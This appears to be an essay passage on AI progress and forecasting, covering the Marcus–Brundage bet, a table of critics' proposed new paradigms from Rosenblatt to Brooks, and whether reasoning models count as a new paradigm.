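Human-level AI has to match only a typical adult, so it is harder to judge whether it already exists. Present systems beat most adults at many tasks that take an hour or a day. The evidence is much weaker for work that takes months to learn, such as handling a particular company's difficult customers, and test scores are a poor measure of that ability. Anyone who claims that human-level AI has arrived still has to show that a system can learn such a job about as well as an ordinary new employee.

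The Marcus–Brundage bet may not settle the matter, because Brundage could lose in 2027 even if human-level AI existed. He wins if AI completes eight of ten tasks, which both men agreed would be strong evidence of general intelligence. They describe four of the tasks as ones that ordinary adults can do, two as needing experts and four as testing the very best people. A system that did everything an ordinary adult or an expert could do would complete six. It would still need two of the other four, which are a Pulitzer-quality book, an Oscar-quality screenplay, a Nobel-quality discovery, and the translation of mathematical proofs or another task at that level.

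### New paradigms from 1958 to 2026

People who point out a limit often propose a new approach to remove it. This table compares their proposals with what eventually worked.

| Who and when | Fault diagnosed | Remedy proposed | What removed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt, 1958 | Machines lack skills that nobody can write down as rules | The perceptron, with one layer of learned connections | Networks with many learned layers |
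| Dreyfus, 1965 | Programs can't handle context and ambiguity | Machines other than digital computers | Neural networks running on digital computers, to a large extent |
| Fuchi, 1981 | Computers are too slow at logical inference | Parallel logic machines | Faster ordinary processors |
| Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | Nobody can train hidden units well | Back-propagation | Back-propagation, later with far more data and computing power |
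| Brooks, 1986 | Robots that plan from a detailed model react too slowly | Layers of simple behaviours | The layers, in simple robots; faster computers and learned vision in cars |
| Zadeh, 2008 | Two-valued logic can't handle everyday language | Computing with words | Language models |
| Chollet, 2019 | AI needs too much practice to learn a new skill | A search for programs, guided by a neural network | Reasoning models, on his own puzzles; still open elsewhere |
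| Marcus, 2020 | Networks fail on cases unlike their training | Hybrids of networks and symbolic programs | Partly broader training, partly tools such as Python; still open |
| LeCun, 2022 | Text leaves out physical common sense | World models that predict embeddings | Larger language models, for many questions in words; still open for physical action |
| Silver and Sutton, 2025 | Models stop learning once training ends | Agents that learn from experience for years | Still open |
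| Brooks, 2026 | Artificial neurons follow a crude design from before 1960, and training them is very expensive | New kinds of artificial neuron, network and learning method | Still open; he expects no clear winner by 2036 |

All eleven faults were real, and six are largely settled. The proposed remedy worked as described in only one of those six cases, back-propagation. Rosenblatt and the younger Brooks were partly right about the remedy, and in the other three cases something else removed the fault. So the older claims were right about the fault but wrong about the remedy in three of the six cases, or in five if a partly successful remedy counts as wrong.

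People tend to forget critics who diagnosed a fault that didn't exist, so this selective list is poor evidence that sceptics usually diagnose correctly. It is better evidence that finding a real fault does not qualify someone to say what will fix it.

Chollet's case shows how hard it can be to assign credit. OpenAI's o3 made the first big jump on his puzzles. OpenAI hadn't published how o3 worked, but Chollet guessed that it was in effect searching for programs written in ordinary language, which would make his remedy at least partly right. Astra provides more direct evidence. ARC Prize found that it wrote notes in a compact code of its own, recording the position of objects and the rules for moving them. When testers let Astra run programs, it built a maze solver and a simulator for the patrols. ARC Prize calls the notes "symbolic world models", combining two terms that the critics favour.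 But no one had designed a separate symbolic part or trained Astra in the way LeCun recommends. AI may have needed such models, as the critics argued, without anyone having to build them in.

### Are reasoning models a new paradigm?

Training by trial and reward turned language models into reasoning models. If reasoning models belong to a new paradigm, critics who said that language models needed something new were right; otherwise, the models' success supports people who expected existing methods to be enough.

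Reasoning models are not a new paradigm if they are judged by their components. Brooks traces the artificial neurons in today's networks to work done between 1943 and 1960, and back-propagation to the years from about 1970 to 1982. Learning from reward is also decades old, and the transformer, the network design behind language models, dates from 2017.

But the same criterion makes it hard to call anything since the 1980s a new paradigm. AlexNet would not qualify, and language models probably wouldn't either. Brooks's prediction of a next big thing "beyond deep learning" would then still be unfulfilled, because language models are deep learning.

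Another test is whether advocates of scaling expected reasoning models in 2020. By that test the models are new, because the scaling laws published that year didn't predict that rewarding long reasoning would produce a jump in ability.

Among later advocates, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected models to gain a great deal from thinking for longer. He wrote this in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), three months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, though he had recently worked at OpenAI and may have known what was coming. Matthews reports in *The AI people have been right a lot* that Aschenbrenner also projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and that the actual figure is heading for $650–700 billion. This supports his judgement about spending but has little bearing on whether he foresaw the training method.

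ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, groups AI systems differently depending on the test. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* separates "base LLMs" from "reasoning systems" for the two older tests but sorts results for the newest one by harness.

The same ambiguity will affect forecasts that are still open. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, who expects no new trends by 2035 beyond transformers, larger-scale training on text, reasoning and the use of more kinds of data. Sutton expects language models to stop being state of the art within about a decade. If the best system of 2035 contains a transformer but learns continuously from experience, both men could claim they were right.

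A fair rule is to choose a definition before the results come in. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM in June 2025, Marcus argued that reasoning models would not overcome the limits of language models, because they still failed on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of discs between three pegs. Since he treated reasoning models as language models when they failed, he should still do so when they succeed. Advocates of scaling should likewise stick to what they claimed in 2020.

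### Why the calls keep coming

The simplest explanation for why people keep calling for new paradigms is that AI systems keep having real faults, and the table is fairly good evidence for this. Fixing one fault also makes the next one more noticeable. For example, when programs couldn't work out what the pronoun "it" referred to in a sentence, nobody complained that they also couldn't learn a job over several months.

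Competition for money and credit probably also contributes. Researchers who need a laboratory for their own approach have to persuade funders that the leading one will fail. Rosenblatt's supporters struggled to get funding while symbolic AI was dominant, and Transformer describes researchers who have left the leading AI companies to try something else, backed by billions of dollars. Marcus complained that LeCun had once dismissed his criticisms of language models and later repeated them without citing him.

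The incentives are well documented, but the claim that they motivate the calls for a new approach is conjecture. LeCun published his alternative in 2022, when he had a secure job at Meta and no company of his own to promote. If financial interest is a reason to distrust calls for a new approach, it is a stronger reason to distrust assurances that none is needed, because the companies that sell language models have far more money at stake than their critics.

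People also stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, as happened with chess and Winograd schemas. Critics often call this moving the goalposts, but sometimes the new judgement is correct. Deep Blue could only play chess, and the pronoun programs of 2019 had little wider competence. This defence is weaker when the same system passes many tests in unrelated subjects, as the leading models now do. Sceptics can avoid the charge of moving the goalposts by saying in advance what would change their minds, as Marcus did with Brundage.
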